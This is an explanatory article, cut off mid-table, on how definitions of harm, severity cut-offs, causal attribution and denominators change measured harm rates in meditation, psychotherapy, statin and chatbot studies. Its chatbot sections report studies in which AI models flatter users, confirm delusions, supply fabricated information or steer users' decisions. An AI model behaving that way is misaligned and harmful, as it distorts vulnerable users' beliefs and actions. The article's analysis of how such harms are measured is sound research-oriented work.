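# How definitions change measured rates of AI-caused harm

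## The parts of a harm rate

A harm rate is how often something bad happens to people who take a drug, undergo a treatment or use a product. Medical researchers have published harm rates for decades, and AI companies and academics now publish similar figures for chatbots, mostly as percentages of users or conversations. The rate depends both on how much harm there is and on what researchers decide before they start counting: what counts as harm, how bad it must be, who judges the cause, how long to watch, how to look for cases, and what total to divide by. Two teams that decide differently can study the same people and get rates that differ more than tenfold.

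In a study of meditation, *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs*, Britton and colleagues (2021) got several rates from a single set of interviews. They studied 96 people who had taken either an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with techniques from talking therapy, or a version of the course built around a single meditation practice. Of these people, 83% had at least one side effect of meditation, 58% had an unpleasant one, 37% had one that interfered with their functioning, and between 6% and 14% had "lasting bad effects".

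Willoughby Britton, the Brown University researcher who led the study, described the procedure on the Mind & Life Podcast's *When Meditation Causes Harm* (2021). At week 20, the end of the trial, an interviewer who had not taught the course went through a list of 44 experiences with each participant. The list came from earlier interviews with long-term meditators and ranged from brighter colours to anxiety and flashbacks. For each item, the interviewer asked whether the experience had occurred, whether meditation had caused it, how long it had lasted, whether it had felt positive, negative or neutral (its valence), and how it had affected the person's life.

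The 83% needs only the first two answers, occurrence and causal link. Someone who noticed richer colours on the walk home, and enjoyed them, is in it. The length of the list matters too, since one "yes" out of 44 is enough. If every item had a mere 4% chance of applying to a given person, and the items were independent of one another, about 83% of people would still report at least one. (Real experiences cluster, so this is only an illustration of the arithmetic.)

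Also requiring the experience to have a negative valence lowers the rate to 58%. Whether that is a rate of harm is debatable, and Britton's own usage varies. The paper's abstract and Brown University's press release about the study, *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful*, both count these experiences as adverse effects. On the podcast, Britton said that a merely unpleasant experience is not an adverse effect, and suggested that such experiences are a normal part of meditation.

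The 37% comes from the question about impact, which set a fairly low bar. Any change in behaviour counted, such as wanting to meditate less, taking an aspirin, or not feeling safe to drive home after the retreat day. For the lowest figures, Britton's team borrowed the phrase "lasting bad effects" from a well-known 2016 survey of psychotherapy patients, which had left "lasting" undefined. The result is a range because the team tried three definitions of "lasting", at least a day, at least a week and at least a month. The 6% at the bottom is for impairment lasting more than a month.

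A person can belong to one of the groups these rates count without belonging to the group before it. Some participants felt detached or emotionally switched off after meditating, which can be a relief to an anxious person, but this feeling tended to predict more serious and longer-lasting impairment. Such a person could meet the test for impact but not the one for valence.

### The formula

Britton's percentages are all measured rates, meaning the number of cases counted divided by the number of people, conversations, messages or miles at risk. An event has to pass four tests before it enters the count:

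measured rate = (events that are severe enough, attributed to the exposure, inside the window and detected) ÷ denominator

The exposure is whatever people were using or undergoing, such as a chatbot or a course. The severity threshold is the lowest severity that counts. The attribution rule is the test for whether the exposure caused the event, and the observation window is the period in which the event must occur. Ascertainment is the method of finding cases, such as a checklist, a search of medical records or an automatic classifier. The denominator is the total that the number of cases is divided by. Researchers write most of this down in a case definition, the rule for which observations count as a case.

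In symbols, give each event *i* a 1 or a 0 on each test, *s* for severity, *a* for attribution, *w* for the window and *f* for being found. With *D* as the denominator, the rate is

*R* = (1/*D*) × Σ *sᵢ* × *aᵢ* × *wᵢ* × *fᵢ*

Because the four numbers are multiplied, an event isn't counted if any of them is zero, however serious the event was. (Where the rate is a share of people, as in Britton's study, a person with several qualifying events counts once.) The formula is simplified in that it ignores false positives. A fallible method can also record events that never happened, which raises the rate.

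Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for three months and have 50,000 conversations. Researchers then interview all of them with a checklist. They count a user as a case if the user's mental health got worse, the change interfered with work or daily life, and the user blames the chatbot. They find 20 cases, a rate of 2% of users. Each later row of the table changes one of these choices and keeps the rest the same.

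| Choice changed | Cases | Denominator | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 users | 2% |
| Severity: any distress counts, however mild | 120 | 1,000 users | 12% |
| Attribution: any cause counts | 90 | 1,000 users | 9% |
| Window: first two weeks only | 5 | 1,000 users | 0.5% |
| Ascertainment: wait for users to complain | 3 | 1,000 users | 0.3% |
| Denominator: conversations | 20 | 50,000 conversations | 0.04% |

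The highest of these rates is 300 times the lowest, even though every row covers the same 1,000 people and the same three months of experiences. Changes can also compound. If mild distress from any cause is included, the count might reach 400, since many people have a bad week in any three months for reasons unrelated to software.

The gap between using a checklist and waiting for complaints can be large in practice. Before going through the 44 items, Britton's interviewer asked an open question about unexpected or unpleasant experiences, and the answers to it alone underestimated the rate by 70%. Britton also admitted on the podcast to writing "no adverse effects" in earlier papers without ever measuring them, which means *f* was zero for every event that nobody volunteered.

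Two methods can produce similar rates of harm but identify different people as harmed. For *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program*, Baer, Crane and colleagues (2020) surveyed 84 schoolteachers and 74 university students after a mindfulness course. Between 3% and 7% said that the course had harmed them, and between 2% and 7% had clearly deteriorated on symptom questionnaires. Only one participant was in both groups.

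A harm rate needs a suitable denominator. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 real-world reports, some of them second-hand, of which 15 (8.1%) involved the companion app Character.AI. This percentage does not measure what share of Character.AI's users came to harm, because it is calculated from the number of reports and not the number of users. Britton had to clear up a similar confusion about a figure from Cheetah House, Britton's support organisation for meditators in difficulty. About one in 50 of the people who asked for a consultation there had psychotic symptoms. People asked for consultations because something had already gone wrong, so the figure does not apply to meditators in general.

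### Prevalence, incidence, events and effects

Prevalence is the share of a group that has a condition at a given moment or during a given period, regardless of when the condition began. Incidence is the number of new cases during a period, divided by the number of people at risk. Suppose none of 1,000 chatbot users was unwell at the start of a three-month period, 20 became unwell during it, and 14 of those had recovered by the last day. The incidence over the three months is 2%, and the prevalence on the last day is 0.6%. The gap is wider for short-lived problems than for chronic ones.

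SPIRIT, a guideline on what clinical trial protocols should contain, defines an adverse event as an untoward occurrence during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. An adverse effect is an adverse event that the treatment caused. If a participant slips on ice on the way to a meditation class, that is an adverse event, but few people would call it an effect of meditation.

Most cases are less obvious than that, and people can be wrong about the cause. Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, ran two trials of a meditation app with distressed volunteers. In the second, 40 of 396 adults (10.1%) reported at least one distressing experience that they attributed to meditating. But some participants had taken only the app's spoken lessons and completed none of its guided meditations,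 and their rate was not significantly different. The comparison has limits because participants chose whether to meditate, and 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, it is a reason for caution about Britton's percentages, which also rely on participants' own judgement of the cause and include no comparison with people who did not meditate.

### Five things that AI reports call harm

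AI adds a complication, because a "harm" figure may not measure harm to anybody. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found the phrase "harms for mental health" applied to suicidal thoughts and delusions, but also to false answers, privacy problems and a lack of regulation. Published figures mostly concern one of five things: the topic of a conversation, signs of distress in the user, a bad reply by the model, the potential for harm, or harm that the AI caused.

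The topic of a conversation is the least direct measure of harm. People who talk to chatbots about suicide, divorce or medication may be better off, worse off or no different as a result. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turn to these systems for mental health, but those surveys measure what people use chatbots for, not whether they were harmed.

Signs of distress are features of what the user writes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a widely quoted figure of this type, that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs don't establish a diagnosis, and they don't show what caused the symptoms, since people had psychotic episodes long before chatbots existed and some now use chatbots during one.

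A bad reply is a model's reply that fails a written standard, and it counts even if no one was hurt or the user wasn't real. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an automatic grader scored OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model as 92% compliant with the company's standard, which leaves 8% of replies below it. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The 8% therefore measures how often replies in deliberately difficult test conversations fell below the standard, not how often ChatGPT harms distressed users.

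Harm potential means features of an interaction that could lead to harm, whether or not harm followed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Potential distortion of beliefs reached the top of a four-level severity scale in 0.076% of conversations, for example when the chatbot confirmed a delusion. When moderate cases and potential distortion of values and actions are also counted, the share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest of any subject. More than nine in ten conversations on even that subject fell below the moderate level, which is a good reason not to use topic as a stand-in for harm.

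Most readers take a harm rate to mean harm caused by the AI, which is the hardest of the five to establish. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by looking for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They checked moderate as well as severe cases, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. They consider the 0.048% a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so. But the rate could also be too high, because a single transcript often doesn't show what the user believed before the conversation.

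Potential harm tends to become caused harm as others summarize a study. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Danish researchers searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots and looked for reports "compatible with potentially harmful consequences". The headline of Aarhus University's *New research* was that chatbots "may worsen mental illness". The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents then covered the study in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which stated that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

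According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the search found notes on 126 patients, and two researchers who read the notes judged that 38 of the patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. Dividing 38 by 126 gives a rate of 30%, while dividing it by the 54,000 patients in the OECD monitor's entry gives 0.07%. Neither figure measures how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned a chatbot in the notes, and an entry compatible with harm may have another explanation.

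## What counts as harm and how severe it must be

Britton's team took the phrase "lasting bad effects", which it used for its strictest figures, from a survey of psychotherapy patients. For that survey, *Patient experience of negative effects of psychological treatment* (print 2016, online 2018), Crawford, Thana and colleagues sent questionnaires to 76,950 people who were having therapy for anxiety or depression, or had recently finished it, at state-funded services in England and Wales. Of the 14,587 people whose replies the team could use, 5.2% agreed that they had experienced "lasting bad effects from the treatment". Researchers who gave a longer questionnaire to other groups of patients have found negative effects in 15% to more than 90% of them. These studies differ in their patients, treatments and case definitions, and the published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the definitions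 contribute to the differences in rates.

### One question about lasting effects

Crawford's wording came from interviews with patients who had answered advertisements about bad experiences of therapy. These patients distinguished temporary upset during therapy from lasting effects, and some found "negative" too weak a word for their experience. The survey therefore used a single statement about "lasting bad effects", with five answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement and "not sure" in the middle. Anyone who agreed, strongly or slightly, counted as a case.

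Some respondents were still in therapy, so they could only guess whether an effect would last. Another 1,099 people, 7.7% of those who answered the question, chose "not sure". Crawford's team grouped them with the people who reported no lasting bad effects. Putting them in the other group would raise the rate to 13%. (The 5.2% also has all 14,587 respondents as its denominator, although 317 of them skipped this question. Without those 317 it is 5.3%.)

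McQuaid, Sanatinia and colleagues (2021), in *Patient experience of lasting negative effects of psychological interventions*, put the same statement to patients who had finished therapy with specialist mental health teams in England. These teams see people with more severe or complicated conditions. Of those who answered, 6.1% strongly agreed that they had lasting bad effects. The rate rises to 14.1% if people who slightly agreed are included, and to 27.8% if those who chose "neutral" are also included. McQuaid's team reported 14.1% as its main result but used the larger group to look for causes, because the neutral respondents were closer in age, gender and ethnicity to the people who reported bad effects. It accepted that some neutral respondents may have had no lasting bad effects.

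When both groups are scored the same way, the specialist patients' rate is 2.7 times that of Crawford's respondents (14.1% against 5.3%). Counting every answer except disagreement, rather than only strong agreement, raises the rate in McQuaid's data by a factor of 4.6.

### Questionnaires with many items

The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) is a German questionnaire with 21 items. The first 15 concern changes in the patient's life, such as feeling worse, arguing more with a partner, struggling to make decisions without the therapist, or worrying that colleagues will find out about the therapy. The other six concern the therapist's conduct and range from hurtful remarks to sexual assault. Patients also mark whether they think a change was caused by the therapy or by something else.

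A patient is normally classed as a case after reporting a single item, so trouble with insurance counts as much as a first suicidal thought. Gerke, Meyrose and colleagues (2020), in *Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy*, found that insurance trouble was the most common side effect among outpatients, at 4.6%. New suicidal thoughts or intentions affected 1%. Someone who had trouble getting insurance after therapy could truthfully report it on the INEP and still disagree with Crawford's statement about lasting bad effects.

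At least one side effect was reported by 15.2% of Gerke's outpatients and 37.3% of a separate group of inpatients. In *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, Richter, Rutschmann and Romanczuk-Seiferth (2024) reported a rate of 45.1% in Berlin. Herzog, Häusler and colleagues (2021) reported the highest of the four rates, 92.3%, in *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program*. CBASP is a therapy for chronic depression in which therapists openly tell patients how the patients' behaviour makes the therapists feel.

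| Study | Patients | Time since treatment | What made someone a case | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzog and colleagues | 52 inpatients with chronic depression | 6 to 12 months | Any negative effect on the 21-item questionnaire | 92.3% |
| Richter and colleagues | 51 day-hospital patients, mixed diagnoses | 3 months | Any of items 1 to 15 | 45.1% |
| Gerke and colleagues | 118 inpatients, mixed diagnoses | 9 months | Any of items 1 to 15, but no misconduct by the therapist | 37.3% |
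| Gerke and colleagues | 197 outpatients, mixed diagnoses | 3.76 years on average | Any of items 1 to 15, but no misconduct by the therapist | 15.2% |

Richter and colleagues concluded that their patients had far fewer negative effects than earlier studies would suggest, and the 92.3% was one of the results they compared themselves with. Part of the gap may come from scoring. Herzog's team described the therapist's conduct as one of the questionnaire's seven areas of negative effects and mentioned no rule for leaving it out. Richter's team left it out of the total, although eight patients felt that the therapist had forced them to do things, four felt hurt by the therapist's statements and two felt ridiculed. Even if those 14 reports came from 14 different people, none of them already in the count, including them would raise the Berlin rate to only 73%. (Richter's team had also removed three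 items about possible crimes by the therapist, but nobody in Herzog's study reported anything of that kind.)

The rest of the gap must have other causes, most obviously differences between the patients. Herzog's patients had severe depression that had mostly resisted earlier treatment, and they spent 12 weeks in an intensive programme. Some INEP items, such as long periods of feeling bad, also closely resemble symptoms of depression, so a patient whose illness persists can easily report one and attribute it to the treatment.

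Gerke's team went further than Richter's and excluded anyone who also reported misconduct from its count of people with side effects, because it defined a side effect as something that correctly performed therapy causes. A patient who felt ridiculed by the therapist and went home feeling worse is therefore not among the 37.3% of inpatients counted as having side effects. Some misconduct was reported by 28.8% of inpatients, mostly hurtful remarks and pressure to do unwanted exercises. If the team applied its rule as written, nobody belongs to both groups, so counting either kind of problem would give 66% of inpatients and 22% of outpatients.

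Inpatients and outpatients rated changes such as feeling worse on different scales, which makes their rates harder to compare. Outpatients could choose only "worse", "unchanged" or "better", while inpatients had a seven-point scale that the researchers later collapsed to the same three categories. Someone who feels very slightly worse may choose "unchanged" out of three options but the mildest negative answer out of seven. The finer scale could therefore have raised the inpatient rate, although Gerke and colleagues found the difference between the two settings too large to attribute to chance.

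The measured rate also depends on how many negative effects a person must report to be counted. In Richter's day hospital study, 45.1% of patients had at least one negative effect, 25.5% had at least two and 9.8% had at least three. The 25.5% figure comes from the paper's table of how many patients reported each number of effects, since its summary gives only the other two.

A rate can also fall because of how researchers combine the items. Herzog and colleagues wrote that 6.1% of patients reported malpractice, their term for six items on the therapist's conduct. But the same paragraph of their paper shows that ten of the 52 patients, or 19%, agreed at least somewhat that the therapist's statements had hurt them. The 6.1% fits an average over the six items, most of which nobody or almost nobody reported. Adding items that few people report lowers such an average, whereas the share of people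 reporting at least one item cannot fall.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The preliminary development and psychometric properties of the Psychotherapy Side Effects Scale*, applied two definitions of harm to the same people, which removes the differences between patients. They asked 420 therapy clients in China to rate 25 possible problems from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely severe), and then asked whether therapy had caused them side effects. Only 39 people (9.3%) said yes, but 101 (24%) scored at least 36 points on the scale, the cut-off the team recommended. Of those 101, 66 had said they had no side effects.

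Chen's team chose a cut-off of 36 because it best separated the people who said yes from the people who said no. In the team's table of alternatives, a cut-off of 33 gives a rate of 31% and a cut-off of 42 gives 15%. The lowest possible score is 25, so one person can reach 36 by rating eleven problems as mild, and another by rating three as extremely severe. Adding up the ratings treats them as about equally affected.

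Researchers also have not agreed on which problems a questionnaire should cover. *Assessing the unwanted* (Herzog, Lauff and colleagues, 2019) compared eight questionnaires and checklists for negative effects of therapy and sorted their contents into 17 areas. No area appeared in all eight, and no two instruments covered the same set of areas. One included the size of the therapy room. Another, a checklist for therapists, listed a very good relationship between patient and therapist as a possible unwanted event, presumably because a patient can become too attached.

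### Getting worse on a symptom scale

Researchers can measure symptoms before and after treatment and count the patients who got worse, an outcome called deterioration, instead of asking patients about harm. Patients then don't have to judge how therapy affected them, but researchers have to decide how much symptoms must worsen to count as deterioration.

Symptom scores vary even when a person's condition does not. Someone might sleep badly the night before a follow-up questionnaire or interpret a question differently. If any increase in the score counted as deterioration, about half of patients would appear to have deteriorated even if nobody's condition had changed.

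The usual remedy is the reliable change index, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax described in 1991. It divides the change in a person's score by the amount of change that measurement error typically produces:

*RC* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) ÷ *S*diff, where *S*diff = *s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the scores before and after treatment, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread across people. The reliability, *r*, is the share of that spread, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. The 2 accounts for error in both scores. On a scale where higher scores mean worse symptoms, an *RC* above 1.96 counts as reliable deterioration. If errors follow a bell curve, 2.5% of people whose condition has not changed will exceed that threshold.

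On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.88, *S*diff is 10 × √0.24, or about 4.9 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a cut-off of about 9.6 points. If 1,000 patients finish therapy exactly as ill as they started, a researcher who counts any rise of at least 3 points will label about 270 of them as worse, while one who uses the 9.6-point cut-off will label about 25.

The stricter cut-off misses people who really did get worse, as the same assumptions show.

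| Real change in the patient's condition | Labelled worse at 3 points | Labelled worse at 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2.5% |
| 5 points worse | 66% | 17% |
| 10 points worse | 92% | 53% |

A patient who truly worsened by 10 points, a full standard deviation, has only a slightly better than even chance of being included in the stricter count. A less reliable questionnaire raises the cut-off, to about 15 points at a reliability of 0.70. Two studies that both report "reliable deterioration" may therefore use quite different cut-offs.

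Deterioration rates are generally much lower than the rates from lists of negative effects. *No pain, no gain revisited* (Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald, 2024) used both methods on outpatients with mild to moderate problems in Maastricht, the Netherlands. Halfway through treatment, 69% had at least one negative experience from a list of 36. By the end, one patient out of 80, or 1.2%, had significantly deteriorated on a standard symptom scale. That rate leaves out patients who did not complete all the questionnaires. People whose therapy is going badly may be more likely to stop filling them in, though the excluded patients had started with similar symptoms to the rest.

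The two percentages are compatible, since a person can feel overwhelmed in the fourth session and be much better by the tenth. The average symptom score in Maastricht fell from 72 to 57. Therapy can also strain a marriage or leave a patient worried about stigma while relieving the depression, and a symptom scale may show only the relief. Similarly, only one participant in Baer and Crane's mindfulness study both reported harm and clearly deteriorated. Deterioration also doesn't show that therapy was responsible. Verkooyen and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 10% of adults in clinical trials end treatment worse than they began, but note that some may already have been getting worse.

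### Which chatbot conversations are about mental health

Chatbot researchers face the same problem of definition one step earlier, when they try to count conversations about mental health. McBain and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, examined 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They had a language model score each conversation from 0 to 2 on four features:

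- how central mental health was to the conversation
- how far the user was looking for help or guidance
- whether the conversation contained terms for diagnoses or treatments
- how severe any distress was

*Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, compares two definitions. Under the conservative one, a conversation counted only if it involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations (about 1,300) qualified. Under the expansive one, any conversation with mental health content counted, regardless of whom it concerned or whether anyone wanted help, and 4.90% (about 30,400) qualified, 23 times as many.

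A psychology student's request for help with an essay on depression or a short story about an anxious detective could meet the expansive definition but would not meet the conservative one. According to epocrates, most of the conversations that met only the expansive definition were closer to everyday emotional and social life than to a medical consultation.

Both percentages measure what conversations were about, not whether harm occurred. The classifier made enough mistakes to make both figures imprecise, though according to epocrates, the gap between them is more reliable than either figure. WildChat also contains only conversations that users agreed to make public, so people with something painful to discuss may have avoided it.

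Other studies that classify conversations by topic define their categories differently. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one analysis in which 1.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another, by Anthropic, in which roughly 6% of a million Claude conversations involved personal guidance. Those categories include ordinary dating advice and leave out the essay on depression, so neither percentage can be used to confirm or contradict McBain's.

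### How Anthropic graded severity

Sharma and McCain studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, which is closer to harm than a conversation's topic is. They call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values.

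This definition leaves out some things that other people would call harm. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars because GPS exists is not disempowerment. They also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intent, reasoning that a chatbot should not empower such a user. The definition also excludes harm to other people, so these rates would not include someone who used Claude to plan a fraud, no matter how severe the harm to the victims.

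The four levels for distorted beliefs ("reality distortion potential" in the paper) depend on what the chatbot did. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Criterion in the paper | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | "AI provides accurate information, corrects user misunderstandings, and maintains appropriate epistemic humility" | All others, about 98% |
| Mild | "AI is sycophantic or fails to challenge minor factual errors" | About 1 in 60 |
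| Moderate | "AI validates questionable beliefs, or fails to challenge misperceptions, or provides biased information" | About 1 in 245 |
| Severe | AI "confirms delusional beliefs" or "provides fabricated information" | About 1 in 1,300 |

"Sycophantic" here means flattering or too ready to agree. Anthropic gives the example of a user who has common symptoms and fears a rare disease. If Claude points out that many conditions cause those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, the rating is "none". If Claude confirms the user's diagnosis without caveats, the rating is "severe", even if the user then forgets about it.

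Adding the levels together gives about 2.2% of conversations with at least mild potential for distorted beliefs, 0.48% with at least moderate potential, and 0.076% with severe potential. The widest definition gives 28 times as many cases as the narrowest, a somewhat larger gap than the one between McBain's definitions.

The choice of severity level also changes which problem looks most common. At the moderate level, potential distortion of actions is most common, at about 1 in 113 conversations, followed by values (1 in 210) and beliefs (1 in 245). The order reverses at the severe level, with beliefs at 1 in 1,300, values at about 1 in 2,100 and actions at 1 in 6,000. A company would worry most about users who let Claude write their messages and make their decisions if it tracked only moderate cases, but about delusions if it tracked only severe ones.

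The wording of the criteria probably explains much of this reversal. A single reply that confirms a delusion could be enough for a severe rating on beliefs, but a severe rating on actions requires the user to hand over many decisions in different areas of life, which few people do within one conversation. The threshold for "severe" is therefore higher for distorted actions than for distorted beliefs.

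### From potential to actual distortion

The researchers call signs that a distortion had taken hold "actualized disempowerment". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720 of the 1.5 million), signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted values. They checked only conversations with at least moderate potential. Dividing the rates by the share of conversations in that group suggests that about one in ten of them showed signs of distorted beliefs and about one in 50 showed signs of distorted actions.

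The signs were things that users wrote. For actions, a typical sign was an expression of regret, as when a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". For beliefs, the signs included acting on a false belief, but Anthropic's summary also mentions remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". This may partly explain why the rate is higher for beliefs, since it is easier for users to say they have had an insight than to come back and admit a mistake.

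Sharma and colleagues treat both rates as likely lower bounds. Some users who regret taking a chatbot's advice never tell it so, and a person can act against their own values without noticing. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so if a user expressed regret in a new chat the following week, it would not count towards the first one. For the same reasons, there may have been cases of distorted values even though the researchers found none. People rarely tell a chatbot that it has replaced their values, and they might not know if it had.

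User ratings support this argument. Anthropic ran the same analysis on conversations in which Claude users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. A definition of harm that depended on complaints would miss the people with the most distorted beliefs, because someone who is pleased with a delusion won't complain about it.

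Actualized distortion does not necessarily involve serious harm. In a group of about 50 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs, the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships, legal trouble and effects on health, but a user who embraces a conspiracy theory and cancels a subscription can also meet the definition. The study gives no separate rate for serious consequences, and Anthropic calls its evidence that people acted on these conversations reasonable but unconfirmed.

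### The case for broad definitions and for narrow ones

The best reason for a broad definition is that it gives early warning. Severe cases are so rare that a change in their rate is hard to tell from chance. Suppose Anthropic released a new model that cut the rate of reality distortion potential by a quarter at every severity level, then compared 100,000 conversations from before the release with 100,000 from after it. Severe cases would fall from about 76 to 57, but that drop of 19 might be chance, which alone typically moves the difference by about 12. Cases of any severity would fall from about 2,150 to 1,610, a drop of 540, far more than the typical chance variation of about 60.

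Effects that sound minor can also matter. In Herzog's programme for chronic depression, the most frequent complaint was dependence on the therapist, which many people would not call harm. Patients who reported more of it were less likely to be responding to treatment six months after leaving hospital. The evidence is thin, because there were only 52 patients and they filled in the questionnaire 6 to 12 months after discharge, when those who were still depressed may have remembered the therapy more negatively. Still, if the researchers had defined harm as serious injury, they would have had no reason to ask about dependence.

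But mild events only give early warning if they are connected to serious ones, and often nobody has shown that they are. Most of the other negative effects in Herzog's study had no clear link to how well patients did. In Maastricht, negative experiences halfway through therapy did not predict symptoms at the end after the researchers adjusted for how ill people were at the start. Claude's conversations with vulnerable or strongly attached users had higher rates of both potential and actualized distortion. This is some evidence of a connection, but the same language model rated vulnerability, attachment and distortion from the same transcripts, so part of the connection may come from the rater.

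A broad definition of harm can count a treatment's benefits against it. Exposure therapy for phobias works by having people face what they fear, which temporarily increases their fear. Gerke and colleagues give this as an example of a side effect that therapists foresee and may even intend. A clinic could minimize its rate of negative effects under such a definition by giving up the treatment. Similarly, a chatbot may upset a user by telling them there is no government plot, and a definition based on distress would count that correction, but not flattery, as harm.

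Counting the people a product has injured requires a narrow definition of harm, with a severity threshold that most readers would recognize as injury. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The same arithmetic gives more than two million if mild cases count, and 48,000 for conversations with signs of actualized distortion. All three figures count conversations, whether or not anyone was hurt, though a headline could present any of them as the number of people harmed by AI.

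Narrow definitions also have drawbacks: they produce small numbers and require evidence that a transcript or symptom score often lacks. McBain's team avoids choosing between broad and narrow definitions by proposing three categories of mental health conversation, each with its own purpose. Crisis conversations require reliable detection and a way to get the user help. When users seek help in clinical terms, the advice should be accurate and refer them to professionals where necessary. Everyday emotional conversations, by far the largest group, raise longer-term questions about dependence and whether a chatbot suits the user's age.

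## Deciding whether the treatment or the AI caused the harm

Someone who feels worse after starting therapy, taking a new drug or using a chatbot might have felt worse anyway. Researchers can judge the cause case by case, or they can compare how often the problem occurs in people with and without the exposure. These methods can give very different answers. In large trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, more than a quarter of people taking a statin had muscle pain or weakness, and so did more than a quarter of those taking a placebo.

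### Asking the person affected

The simplest attribution rule is to ask people what they think caused the problem. *Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021) did this in a telephone survey of 244 people in Germany who were in therapy or had been in the past six years. A market research company screened 5,562 randomly chosen adults to find them, though only about half of those who qualified took part. Interviewers asked about 20 possible negative effects and, for each one that had occurred, how much of a burden it had been and whether it came from the treatment or something else.

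Of these people, 83.2% had at least one negative effect, and 56.6% had at least one that they attributed to therapy. The attribution rule alone therefore lowers the rate by about a third. (With 244 people, sampling error on the 56.6% is about six percentage points either way.)

The most common effect was the return of unpleasant memories, which 57.8% of the sample reported. About two-thirds of those people linked it to therapy. Few people had become dependent on their therapist, but those who had often attributed it to the treatment. That is hard to dispute, because the dependence could not have developed without therapy. The causes of sleep problems and stress are harder to judge. Most of the sample had sought help for low mood or anxiety, both of which can disturb sleep, and patients can't observe how well they would have slept without therapy.

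Researchers can test people's judgement of the cause if they have a convincing placebo. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, recruited 200 people in England and Wales who had stopped, or were considering stopping, a statin because of muscle symptoms. Each person was due to take identical-looking pills for a year, with a statin for three two-month periods and a placebo for the other three, in random order. Neither the participants nor their doctors knew which was which. After each period, participants reported any muscle symptoms and whether something else, such as strenuous exercise, explained them.

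Participants had symptoms with no other explanation in 54.4% of the statin periods and 51.6% of the placebo periods, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The symptoms were real, but on average they were about as bad on the placebo. Some participants may still have been right to blame the statin. Of the 113 people who discussed their results at the end, 17 had average symptom scores at least one point higher (out of ten) on the statin, though chance would produce some differences of that size. Also, 43% of participants did not complete the trial.

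Chatbots have no real equivalent of a placebo, because people usually know whether they are using a chatbot. A company could approximate a placebo test by switching volunteers between a more flattering and a less flattering version of a model without telling them which they had. If they blamed both versions equally often for their bad weeks, their attributions would be poor evidence that flattery was the cause.

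### Asking an expert

In drug safety, someone other than the patient usually assesses the cause. One common method is the WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. An assessor reads the case and chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (while waiting for more information) or unassessable. The system is designed to leave a lot to the assessor's judgement.

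Anyone calculating a rate then has to decide which categories count. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) examined 48 suspected drug reactions in patients admitted to four South African hospitals. Two assessors rated each case with the WHO-UMC system, and two others used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of short questions, which gave 96 ratings for each method.

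| Lowest category that counts as a drug reaction | WHO-UMC ratings that count | Liverpool ratings that count |
|---|---|---|
| Certain or definite | 8 (8%) | 3 (3%) |
| Probable | 19 (20%) | 32 (33%) |
| Possible | 49 (51%) | 57 (59%) |

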